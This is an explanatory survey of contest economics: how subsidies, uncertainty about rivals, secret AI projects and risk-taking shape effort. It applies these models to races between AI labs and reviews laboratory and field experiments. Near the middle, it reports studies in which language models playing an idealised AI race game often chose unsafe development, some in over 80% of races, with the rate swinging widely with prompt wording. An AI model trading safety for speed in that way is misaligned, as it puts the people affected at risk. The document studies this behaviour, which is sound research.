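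This adjustment takes time if the others cannot get their entry costs back. Five ordinary contestants in that position would all stay when the backed entrant arrived. Each would cut its effort from 16 to about 8, but total effort would rise from 80 to 91. Three of them would drop out only when they had to pay again, as a lab might when its next training run required a new data centre.

The result also fails if the backers value the prize too highly. At a valuation of 400, one ordinary contestant remains and the backed entrant spends 64. Above 400, no ordinary contestant can recover its entry cost, so the backed entrant has no rivals and needs only a token effort.

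Backers who don't need a full return have similar effects. An entrant whose backers are content to lose half of what it spends will compete like one that values the prize twice as highly. If a government or philanthropist pays only the entry cost of a sixth, ordinary contestant, total effort rises from 80 to 83. But the original five no longer cover their entry costs, so one of them eventually leaves and the total returns to 80. Entry-cost subsidies raise total effort permanently only if they support more than five contestants.

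Backers may also be wrong about the prize. If everyone believes that a prize worth 100 is worth 200, seven contestants enter and spend 171 on effort and 28 on entry, almost twice the prize's true value. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence also affects entry, both by making a contestant think it is more likely to win and by changing how much effort everyone makes. If enough contestants are sufficiently overconfident, total effort can exceed the value of the prize even on average.

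Contestants might overspend without mistaken beliefs if they survive by doing better than their rivals. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* studies which strategies would last in a small population if successful ones spread. Contestants enter more often and try harder than in a Nash equilibrium, and they can spend more than the prize is worth even when luck matters heavily. In a small population, a strategy can spread by hurting rivals more than it hurts its user. AI labs could face similar pressure if investors judged them mainly by rank and stopped funding those that fell behind.

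## What happens when contestants do not know how many rivals they face?

A company working on an invention often can't tell how many others are pursuing the same idea. Entrants in an open competition may not know either. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a programming contest, but Ryvkin and Drugov note that many were not active. Contestants like these must choose their effort without knowing how many rivals they face.

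### Effort in a lottery contest

When n equal contestants each spend x, one more unit of effort is worth V(n − 1)/(n²x) to the contestant that makes it. A contestant that doesn't know n averages this gain over the numbers it thinks possible. Setting the average equal to 1, the cost of the unit, gives

x = V · E[(n − 1)/n²],

where E stands for the average over the contestant's beliefs about n. The contestant works out what it would spend for each possible number and takes the average.

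With a prize worth 100, a contestant would spend 25 if it knew there were two contestants and 18.75 if it knew there were four. If it thinks two and four are equally likely, it spends 21.9, almost the same as the 22.2 it would spend if it knew there were three.

A chance of having no rival matters much more, because a lone contestant needs to make only a token effort, which adds nothing to the average. In each row of the next table, the contestant expects three contestants on average, including itself.

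| Number of contestants, in the contestant's view | Effort |
|---|---|
| Three for certain | 22.2 |
| Two or four, equally likely | 21.9 |
| One, three or five, equally likely | 12.7 |
| One or five, equally likely | 8.0 |

Uncertainty can also raise individual effort slightly. A contestant that thinks there are equally likely to be three or five contestants in total spends 19.1, compared with 18.75 if it knows there are four.

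### Why contestants should expect more company than outsiders do

Suppose an organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to draw two or four contestants from a large pool. An outsider should think the two numbers equally likely, but a contestant that is drawn should think four twice as likely as two, because each member of the pool is twice as likely to get in when the organiser draws four. The contestant then spends 20.8, instead of the 21.9 it would spend at equal odds.

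Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* gives an extreme example in which a game has either one player or a million, with equal probability. Anyone who turns out to be a player should think the odds are a million to one that there are others.

In the coin-toss contest, total effort is 41.7 with two contestants and 83.3 with four, averaging 62.5. Three contestants who knew their number would spend 66.7 in total. The average is lower because each additional contestant adds less to total effort than the one before, so the loss from sometimes having two is larger than the gain from sometimes having four.

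Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, prove that total effort is always lower when the number of contestants is uncertain than when it is known in advance and equal to the expected number, provided that at least one contestant is certain to take part. They suggest that this may help explain why measured spending on rent-seeking is much lower than other theories predict.

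The condition matters because if a coin decided between two contestants and none, the average number would be one and total effort would average 25. A single contestant who knew it was alone would make almost no effort. In *A note on Poisson contests*, Kahana and Klunover allow for the possibility that nobody enters. They find that uncertainty lowers total effort if the number of contestants follows a Poisson distribution with an average of at least two and returns to effort do not increase. In a lottery contest with an average of three contestants, total effort is 53.9, compared with 66.7 when there are known to be three.

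This inference from one's own presence assumes that the same process selects every contestant. A contestant that would have taken part regardless learns nothing about the number of rivals from being there.

### When each potential rival may or may not turn up

In *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, Lim and Matros (2009) study a fixed pool of potential contestants, each of whom takes part independently with the same probability. The next table shows how effort in a lottery contest depends on that probability and on the size of the pool.

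| Chance that each takes part | Pool of 4: effort of each participant | Pool of 4: average total effort | Pool of 10: effort of each participant | Pool of 10: average total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 48.0 |
| 50% | 20.1 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 77.0 |
| 75% | 20.8 | 62.4 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| 100% | 18.75 | 75 | 9 | 90 |

Lim and Matros prove that average total effort always rises with the size of the pool and with the probability that each member takes part. If the pool has more than two members, individual effort rises with that probability at first and then falls. When few members are likely to take part, a larger pool makes each participant try harder, because it mainly raises the chance of having any rival at all. When most are likely to take part, a larger pool discourages each participant, as it does when the number of contestants is known.

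As in the all-pay auction with random entry, contestants' total effort sometimes exceeds the value of the prize. With a prize of 100 and ten potential contestants, each with a 25% chance of taking part, each participant spends 19.2. Total effort therefore exceeds 100 whenever six or more take part, which happens about 2% of the time. If six contestants knew there were six of them, they would spend only 83 in total.

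### What risk aversion changes

Münster (2006) studied attitudes to risk in the same kind of pool, as Jiao (2011) notes in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*. Risk aversion can raise or lower effort, depending on how likely the contestant is to win. A contestant that will probably lose dislikes spending effort on a small chance of winning, because that effort makes losing worse. One that will probably win can use extra effort as insurance against an unlucky loss.

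For example, suppose contestants would accept 38 for certain instead of a 50% chance of 100, and are equally averse to risk at any level of wealth. If they know there are three contestants, each spends 17.8, compared with 22.2 for contestants who don't mind risk. If they think two and four contestants are equally likely, each spends 18.1 rather than 21.9. But if each thinks it has a 90% chance of being alone and a 10% chance of facing one rival, it spends about 4.0 rather than 2.5. Contestants this averse to risk spend more than those who don't mind it only when their overall chance of winning is above about 58%.

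### Does announcing the number change effort?

In a lottery contest with contestants who don't mind risk, announcing the number of contestants doesn't change their average effort. If they think two and four contestants are equally likely, each spends 25 when told there are two and 18.75 when told there are four. The average, about 21.9, is exactly what each spends when told nothing.

Jiao, in work with Fu and Lu, shows when this result holds. Let each contestant's chance of winning be its share of some function f of effort, with f′ the rate at which f rises. If the number is known, each contestant's effort x satisfies

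f(x)/f′(x) = V(n − 1)/n².

If contestants don't know how many rivals they face, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible numbers. In a Tullock contest with power r, the left-hand side, f/f′, is x/r, so effort is proportional to the right-hand side and averaging doesn't change expected total effort. Jiao proves that this holds only for Tullock contests. In other contests, announcing the number raises total effort if f/f′ is concave (it rises more and more slowly with effort) and lowers it if f/f′ is convex (it rises faster and faster). Announcing only a range, such as "between three and five", is never the best policy in either case.

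Announcing the number of contestants may change average spending very little. If f(x) is the logarithm of 1 + x, which makes f/f′ convex, contestants who think a field of two and a field of four are equally likely spend 8.65 without an announcement and 8.64 on average with one. If they think one and five contestants are equally likely, the figures are 3.98 and 3.40. Here too, most of the effect comes from the chance of having no rival.

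Organisers may also be unable to keep the number secret. Lim and Matros find that an organiser who decides after seeing the number always reveals it. In the coin-toss contest, an organiser who wants high effort would announce when there are two contestants, because this raises each one's effort from 20.8 to 25. Contestants who heard nothing would then conclude that there were four. Jiao suggests that an organiser could make silence credible by handing the contest to an independent party or by building a reputation for silence over many contests.

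*Disclosure Policy in Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Stochastic Entry* finds that, with two unequal contestants, an announcement can change total effort even in a lottery contest. Suppose one contestant values the prize at 100 and always takes part, while the other values it at 60 and takes part half the time. Total effort averages 19.8 without an announcement and 18.75 with one. Without an announcement, the stronger contestant holds back because it may be alone, and this evens the contest. If the weaker contestant is the one that always takes part, it holds back instead, and total effort without an announcement averages only 14.2.

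In all-pay auctions, not knowing the number of rivals can raise or lower effort, depending on how costs rise with effort. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2017), in *On disclosure policies in all-pay auctions with stochastic entry*, find that an organiser who wants high effort should conceal the number of contestants if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and disclose it if each costs less.

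Revealing the number of contestants can change the best single effort even when it does not change total effort. *Population uncertainty and revealing contestants* (2021) finds that with a Poisson number of contestants, revealing the number raises the winner's average payment if many contestants are expected and lowers it if few are. The same pattern appears when a coin toss sets the number of equal contestants in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 100. If the toss decides between two and four contestants, the best single effort averages 61.9 when the number is announced and 56.8 when it is not. If it decides between one and two, the averages are 33.3 and 38.9. In both cases, average total effort is the same with or without the announcement.

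These predictions assume that contestants calculate well. In the laboratory, *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* found that announcing the number of contestants strongly increased total effort when staying out of the contest paid well, though theory predicted no effect.

### Secret AI projects

A government or company might be developing advanced AI in secret. Suppose the visible labs can see one another but not the hidden project, which can see all of them. The race is a lottery contest, and every contestant values winning at 100. The hidden project knows the true number of contestants, so its effort differs from the visible labs' effort. Solving for both efforts gives these values for each visible lab.

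| Visible labs | No hidden project | 50% chance of one | One for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 11.1 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 16 | 15.2 | 13.9 |

A lab that thought it had no rivals tries much harder once it suspects a hidden one. When several labs already compete openly, the same suspicion slightly reduces each lab's effort. If the hidden project exists, total effort still rises, because the project adds more effort than the other labs cut. So if one of these labs cites a possible secret project as its reason to speed up, it is relying on something outside this model, such as a belief that the secret project is much stronger than the known rivals.

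The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, looks more like the first row. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), attributes part of the American preference for speed over safety to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But it also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. A project that has acquired other reasons to finish may not slow down when it no longer fears a rival.

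A lab's own existence isn't strong evidence of hidden projects, because most labs would be racing whether or not a secret project existed. The lab's own results are better evidence. If it finds that building a powerful system takes less computing power or skill than it expected, other well-funded groups are more likely to have built one too.

In the model, whether a hidden project benefits from secrecy also depends on how many visible labs it faces. Against a single visible lab that sees a 50% chance that a hidden project exists, the project gains 44 on average by staying hidden and 25 by revealing itself. Against three visible labs, it gains 4.4 by staying hidden and 6.25 by revealing itself, because the others reduce their effort when they learn of a fourth contestant. Real projects may have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods from theft.

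The case for disclosure is clearest when one lab is far ahead and has no rival. Reliable evidence of this, such as inspection results, would let the lab slow down. But inspections might instead find a rival. With one visible lab and a 50% chance of a hidden project, total effort averages 25 if everyone learns the truth and 22.2 if any such project stays hidden. With three visible labs and the same chance of a hidden project, the averages are 70.8 and 70.7, so counting projects would hardly change average effort.

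Revealing how capable the projects are is different from revealing how many there are. Emery and colleagues model two rivals that each trade safety for performance. When rivals learn each other's capability, those far apart compete less, while those close together cut more corners on safety. Using an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When chance plays a larger role, public knowledge is often safer.

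Jiao finds that in all-pay auctions where contestants differ in ability and the cost of effort is proportional to effort, hiding their abilities from one another raises expected total effort, whatever the distribution of abilities. This is another reason for anyone who wants less effort to favour openness. But two leading labs that learn they are almost level may still race harder.

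## Do more rivals push contestants towards riskier strategies?

So far, contestants have chosen only how much effort to make, but many can also choose between a reliable approach and a long shot. A research team can refine a method that works or try an untested one, and an AI lab can release a model before or after testing it thoroughly. The number of rivals affects this choice even if effort stays the same.

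### When a long shot becomes the better choice

Suppose each of n contestants can either play safe and get a known score or gamble. A gambler has a 25% chance of beating every safe player and otherwise finishes behind them all. The best score wins, and contestants who tie for it are equally likely to win.

If all n contestants play safe, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A contestant that switches to gambling wins 25% of the time, however many safe rivals it has. Gambling is therefore the better choice against safe rivals when there are at least five contestants. With four, the two choices are equally good.

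If everyone gambles, each contestant again wins one time in n. A contestant that switches to playing safe wins only if all n − 1 others fail, which happens with probability 0.75ⁿ⁻¹. Everyone gambling is therefore an equilibrium if 1/n is at least 0.75ⁿ⁻¹. With eight contestants, each gambler wins 12.5% of the time and a lone safe player would win 13.3%, so switching pays off. With nine, the chances are 11.1% and 10.0%, so it doesn't.

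When the number of contestants, n, is five to eight, each gambles with some probability q. A safe player wins if no gamble succeeds and at least one contestant plays safe, which happens with probability (1 − q/4)ⁿ − (3q/4)ⁿ. In equilibrium, gambling and playing safe must be equally good, so this probability must equal the average share of contestants who play safe, 1 − q.

| Contestants | Chance that each gambles | Chance that at least one gamble succeeds |
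|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 72% | 70% |
| 7 | 87% | 82% |
| 8 | 97% | 89% |
| 9 | 100% | 92% |

Contestants in this example gamble because each new rival shrinks a safe player's share of the wins, not because they enjoy risk or have fallen behind. If the gamble had a 10% chance of success, they would start taking it only when there were at least eleven contestants, so a race among three or four labs should attract only gambles with fairly good odds.

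### When contestants can choose any fair bet

Whitmeyer's *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) uses a model by Seel and Strack in which each contestant watches a randomly changing value and decides when to stop. The highest final value wins, and a contestant whose value hits zero is stuck there. If the value has no tendency to rise or fall, choosing when to stop amounts to choosing a fair bet, which leaves the contestant's average final value unchanged.

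Suppose every contestant starts with 10. In equilibrium, the chance of winning must be proportional to the final result, because otherwise some bets would be better than others. Each contestant averages 10 and wins one time in n, so a result of y must win with probability y/(10n). That probability reaches 1 at 10n, so no one aims for a higher result.

| Contestants | Highest possible result | Chance that a contestant ends below 1 | Average best result |
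|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 18% | 18.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 29% | 22.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 60% | 52.6 |

With ten contestants, most lose over nine tenths of what they started with, but the best result averages more than five times the starting value. An organiser that needs only one excellent result may welcome this. Whitmeyer finds that the organiser can raise the average best result further by charging a fee to submit entries.

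*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) finds that risk-taking limits how much an organiser trying to identify the ablest contestants gains from a larger field. Lower standards discourage risk-taking, so the contestants who pass are more likely to be able.

### Having many rivals and being behind

A contestant may also gamble because it is behind. To separate this from the effect of the number of rivals, suppose each contestant's result follows a bell curve and one contestant can double the spread of its results without changing its average. Its rivals are all alike and keep their usual spread. In the next table, "ahead" and "behind" mean that the contestant's average is above or below its rivals' by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of a rival's results. Each cell gives the contestant's chance of winning before and after it doubles its spread.

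| Position | 2 contestants | 4 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% → 50% | 25% → 35% | 10% → 24% |
| Ahead | 76% → 67% | 55% → 53% | 34% → 41% |
| Behind | 24% → 33% | 7% → 19% | 2% → 12% |

With two contestants, the effect of extra risk depends only on position. It helps the follower, hurts the leader and makes no difference to a contestant who is level. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, likewise conclude that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one. In the two-player race in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the choice also depends on the return from the gamble. The follower takes a risky move even when its return is low, while the leader takes one only when the return is high.

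The "level" row shows the effect of the number of contestants. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* shows that a riskier approach is better when fewer than half of the contestants win, and a safer one when more than half do. With a single prize, this favours risk when there are three or more contestants. The contestants in the first example play safe in slightly larger fields because their gamble fails three times in four, while a wider bell curve gives an above-average result half the time.

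The two effects work against each other for a leader. With four contestants, the leader still does slightly better by playing safe, but with ten it needs an exceptional result to beat everyone, so it gains from taking more risk. In a race among a few labs, whether a lab is ahead or behind would probably affect its risk-taking more than one more rival would.

### What gambling does to effort

Hvide (2002) finds in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* that contestants who can choose both effort and risk take too much risk and make little effort. When luck largely decides the result, extra effort rarely changes who wins. In the earlier example of a contest with luck, doubling the amount of luck halves everyone's effort. Hvide shows that an organiser can restore effort by giving the highest prize to the most moderate result, but it is hard to see how a technology market could do that.

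Contestants in Hvide's model can take risks with no limit on how badly they do. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) instead assumes that output cannot fall below zero and that contestants can make any fair bet within that limit. Under these assumptions, letting them gamble can raise both their effort and their earnings.

Whether gambling raises or lowers effort can depend on the number of contestants. Suppose the highest output wins a prize worth 100, and an effort of x costs x²/2. Without gambling, this is an all-pay auction in which contestants randomise their effort and make no profit on average. Average effort is about 28.3/(n + 1), where n is the number of contestants. If they can gamble, they all make the same steady effort of 10/√n and use bets to make their output unpredictable. Steady effort costs less than randomised effort with the same average, because each extra unit costs more than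 the last, and each contestant keeps half of its expected winnings as profit. Gambling lowers average effort from 9.4 to 7.1 with two contestants, but raises it from 2.6 to 3.2 with ten. It raises effort when there are six or more contestants.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, also let contestants choose both effort and risk. They find that giving the whole prize to the top performer maximises expected effort for many kinds of cost. This suggests that splitting the prize could reduce effort in a race even when rivals can gamble. The result in *Hail Mary Pass* differs in part, because a single prize is best in its model only when the organiser has a small budget.

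### When variety among gambles is useful

Research contestants also choose whether to gamble on the same idea as their rivals. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, study two firms when only the better of their results matters to society. The firm that produces it collects its full value, and the other gets nothing.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that competing firms often choose projects that are riskier than is best for society. In their example, one firm's result is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 5. The other firm can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. The wider project raises the second firm's average winnings by 0.28, but 0.06 of this comes from the first firm, so society gains only 0.22. If the wider project cost 0.25 more, the second firm would still choose it, although society would lose. They prove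 that firms take excessive risks as long as the chance of a result does not fall too steeply as quality rises.

They also find that rival projects tend to be too similar. Suppose one approach to a problem has a 30% chance of working and an independent approach has a 15% chance. The solution is worth 100, and firms that succeed share that value. If both firms use the first approach, each earns 15 on average. A firm that switched to the second would earn 12.75, so neither switches. Society gains 30 on average, but would gain 40.5 if the firms tried different approaches.

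A third firm changes this. If all three used the first approach, each would earn 10, but one that switched would earn 12, so one switches and society gets the better mix. *Modifying Variability and Correlations* supports this conclusion, finding that contestants should try to differ from one another when few can win.

*The road not taken* reaches a similar result with a more detailed model of the market. Its firms choose among approaches that are equally likely to work but differ in cost. Cheaper approaches attract more firms, which then have to compete with one another if their approach succeeds. More intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication.

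Variety is most useful when failures do little harm. In the first example of this section, the chance that at least one of nine independent gamblers succeeds is 92%. If they all bet on the same idea, it is 25%.

But when failures harm outsiders, each failure adds to the harm, while extra successes add no benefit. Suppose that a safe result is worth 1 to society, a successful gamble is worth 2, and each failed gamble does 0.1 of harm to outsiders. With nine contestants, society would do best if five gambled, but all nine do. With three contestants, society would do best if two gambled, but none does. AI labs might therefore experiment too little with new research methods when there are few of them, and take too many chances with safety when there are many.

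### Experiments with an idealised AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people to play companies in a technological race. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished. Each race had two companies. In each round, a company could develop its technology safely and move one step, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round.

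From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The company in the lead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied for the lead split them. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

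Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The rules may explain why the cap made so little difference. In a nine-round game with a cap of 90%, a company that makes one unsafe choice against a rival that makes none wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback. It earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both always play safe.

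Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.11). When a player had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show how the number of rivals affects risk-taking.

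*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first study, tested language models on the same game. It compared them with people only in the two-player version. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while averages for the seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A clustering algorithm found eleven patterns of play. Human players used all eleven, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games.

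Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models:

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model's unsafe play rose steadily with the number of companies, although the rules give a reason to expect more unsafe play in larger groups. A company that breaks a two-way tie raises its prize from 50 points to 100, while one that breaks a five-way tie raises it from 20 to 100.

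This is weak evidence against the theory, and Pham and colleagues do not treat the differences as an effect of group size. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and cap, and had no matching two-player races. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If every company played safe, each earned 1 point a round with two companies, 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

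The models' position in the race had no consistent effect either. With no added instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it did so 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because unsafe choices had put the company in the lead.

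The wording of the prompt mattered far more than position or group size. Changing the executive in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-tolerant raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

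## What do experiments and field data show?

Laboratory experiments on ordinary contests have tested the effect of the number of rivals more directly than the AI race games have. Their main advantage over field data is that the experimenter can see effort. In the field, researchers usually see only results, such as a golf score or a patent, and have to infer effort from them.

### Lottery contests in the laboratory

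Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, ran lottery contests at the University of Pittsburgh with 156 participants in groups of two, four or nine. In each of ten rounds, participants received 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them on a chance to win 1,000 more. Each participant's group size stayed the same, but their rivals changed every round. After each round, participants learned how much their rivals had spent in total. The experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen round, at 100 tokens to the dollar.

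| Group size | Average effort, theory | Average effort, actual | Group total, theory | Group total, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 |

People in groups of four each spent 9% less than people in pairs, but theory predicts 25% less. People in groups of nine each spent about as much as people in pairs, but theory predicts 60% less. Together, the members of a group of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize, so each lost about 215 tokens a round on average. Given how much the others were spending, a member of a group of nine would have done best to spend nothing.

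In larger groups, more people spent little or nothing, but more people also spent very large amounts. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the averages stayed steady.

Lim and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to mistakes. Someone who picked a number at random would spend 600 tokens on average in a group of any size. Mistakes therefore pull the average up towards 600, and they can raise it most in groups of nine, where the theoretical recommendation is only 99. People also made more mistakes in larger groups. When participants in pairs changed their spending between rounds, 65% of the changes were in the direction that would have earned them more against their rival's last spending. In groups of nine, 49% were, which is no better than chance.

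The experiment had only three sessions for each group size, and the session averages for groups of nine ranged from 251 to 380 tokens, so a small fall in individual effort could have gone unnoticed. Ten rounds may also be too few for people to learn. Spending in the groups of nine fell from about 345 tokens in the first round to 307 in the last, and at that pace they would have needed about 50 more rounds to reach the predicted 99. Participants were also given their tokens. Other experiments find that people spend less when they start with less than the prize is worth, so the generous allowance probably raised spending.

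Earlier experiments came closer to the predicted fall in individual effort. Lim and colleagues report that Sheremeta found lower spending, relative to the prize, in four-person contests than in two-person ones. Anderson and Stafford also found that people generally spent less against more opponents, although average spending was higher in five-person contests than in contests of two or four. People spend more than theory predicts in most laboratory contests, but the fall in individual effort appears less consistently.

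### Choosing whether to enter

*Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2012) reports experiments in which participants could enter a contest or stay out and earn something else. In theory, people keep entering until both choices earn the same on average. Larger prizes attracted more entrants and more spending, as theory predicts, but not in the predicted amounts. Entrants earned more than those who stayed out when the prize was large, and less when it was small.

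Large prizes attracted too few contestants, or contestants who spent too little, while small prizes attracted too many or led them to spend too much. This counts against the claim that, with free entry, contestants reliably spend as much in total as the prize is worth. Individual spending generally fell when more people had entered, but the larger number of entrants may not have caused the drop. Participants chose whether to enter, so the people in a crowded contest may have differed from those in an almost empty one.

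Theory predicts spending better when contestants don't know how many rivals they face. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017), in *Contests with group size uncertainty*, tested Lim and Matros's model by varying the number of potential contestants and the chance that each took part. The results gave the theory considerable support, both on how much people spent and on whether spending rose or fell. The usual overspending was much smaller when participants had a real chance of facing no rivals.

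This may help to explain an odd result in *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry*. Announcing the number of entrants raised total effort when staying out paid well, but had no effect when it paid little. Fewer people entered when staying out paid well, so entrants who were not told the number had more reason to think they might be alone. Announcing that there were rivals removed that doubt, and the usual overspending may then have returned. If so, people overspend much less when they are unsure whether they have an opponent.

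### Luck, students and trout

In Ryvkin and Drugov's model, adding rivals can raise or lower individual effort, depending on how common very good luck is. List, Van Soest and colleagues derived a similar result in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* (2014) and tested it on 136 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost that rose with the square of the effort, and then received a random number between −100 and 100. The student with the highest sum of the two in each group won 5 euros, and the others got 2. Depending on the session, low random numbers were more common than high ones, all were equally likely, or high ones were more common. Every student played ten rounds in a group of two and ten in a group of four.

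The theoretical efforts in the next table come from the formula of List and colleagues and assume that students don't mind risk.

| Luck | Theory, group of 2 | Theory, group of 4 | What students did in groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numbers more common | 33.3 | 22.9 | Clearly less effort than in pairs |
| All equally likely | 25 | 25 | 2.5 less effort, not statistically significant |
| High numbers more common | 33.3 | 42.9 | Almost the same effort |

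The first two rows fit the theory. In the third, the theory predicted that effort would rise by more than a quarter, but it hardly changed. List and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which makes the predicted rise much smaller. About 80% of the students were risk-averse in a separate test. They also report that effort rose with group size after adjusting for risk attitudes and changes over time. That evidence is less convincing than the plain averages, because the experimenters could not assign the students' attitudes to risk.

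With two players, the first and third kinds of luck in the experiment produce mathematically the same game. Yet students tried harder in the first, a difference with an 8% probability of arising by chance, so some of the gaps between treatments may come from how the game was presented.

List and colleagues then moved to a commercial trout pond. Anglers there cast and reel in continuously, so the number of casts directly measures their effort, which field studies can rarely do. Each session had 16 anglers, who competed in groups of two or eight and knew who their rivals were. Trout swim in schools, and each angler could fish only the stretch of water in front of them, so few anglers were lucky at any moment. This corresponds to the first row of the table.

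The anglers made fewer casts when they had more competitors, as the theory predicts for this kind of luck. But the experiment tested only one kind of luck, so it couldn't show that luck was the reason. The lottery model of contests also predicts less effort in groups of eight than in pairs, as does the psychological theory described next.

### The N-effect

In the economic models, a rival discourages a contestant by changing the contestant's chance of winning. In 2009, Garcia and Tor claimed in *The N-Effect* (N is the number of competitors) that people also try less hard because they know there are many competitors, even if their chance of winning stays the same.

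Their most direct test was a short general-knowledge quiz given to 74 students in university libraries. All were asked to finish as fast as they could without making mistakes, and told that the fastest 20% would win $5. Those who thought they were competing against 10 people took 28.95 seconds on average, while those who thought there were 100 took 33.15. The difference is about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and only just reaches statistical significance.

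The other evidence is more indirect. Across the 50 American states, average scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, were lower where more people took the test at each venue. The correlation was −0.68, and −0.35 after adjusting for income, parents' education and other differences between states. Scores on a reasoning test given to 1,383 University of Michigan students were also lower in larger sessions, with a correlation of −0.56 across 22 sessions. But there was no prize for outscoring the others in the room, and the students who came to the busiest sessions may have differed from the others in ways that adjusting only for gender would miss.

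Garcia and Tor think the mechanism is social comparison. People push themselves when they can measure their performance against particular rivals, and they can't do that with a crowd. In an online survey, 47 students imagined a 5-kilometre race in which the top 10% would each win $1,000. On a scale from 1 to 7, they said they would push themselves harder in a field of 50 (5.43) than in a field of 500 (4.89), and the difference came mainly from students who habitually compare themselves with others. Only about a fifth of the students invited replied, and what people say they would do in an imaginary race is weak evidence of how hard they would run in a real one.

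Another objection is that the economic model can explain the effect without the psychology. Even if the percentage of winners is fixed, a contestant's chance of winning can depend on the size of the field. Suppose the top 20% win, and a contestant is better than 70% of the population. In a field of 10, the rivals may happen to be weak, and the contestant has about a 20% chance of finishing in the top two. In a field of 100, this luck averages out, and the chance of finishing in the top 20 is about 1%, so the contestant has a good reason to give up. For someone better than 90% of the population, the chance of winning instead rises from 77% to almost 100%. Garcia and Tor's 2010 reply included a further experiment in which the effect persisted.

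Larger studies have since found the effect again, but it was smaller and had a different explanation. In the only one that measured real effort, Yang and Chattopadhyay (2022), in *Motivation to compete*, asked people recruited online for ideas for new instant noodle flavours, with a $5 prize for each person in the top 10%. The 574 people whose answers counted came up with an average of 3.76 ideas when told that 20 people were competing, and 3.27 when told there were 2,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of competitors therefore reduced the number of ideas by 13%, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

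Three of their other experiments asked people whether they would sign up for a contest:

| Contest | Size of field | Would sign up, small field | Would sign up, large field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap bottle design | 40 or 4,000 | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Four weeks of exercise | 50 or 5,000 | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Advert design | 20 or 2,000 | 74.7% | 61.9% |

In all four experiments, people in large fields compared themselves with rivals about as much as people in small fields did, so social comparison can't explain the difference. People in large fields thought they were less likely to win, even though the stated odds were the same, and they thought the same prize was smaller.

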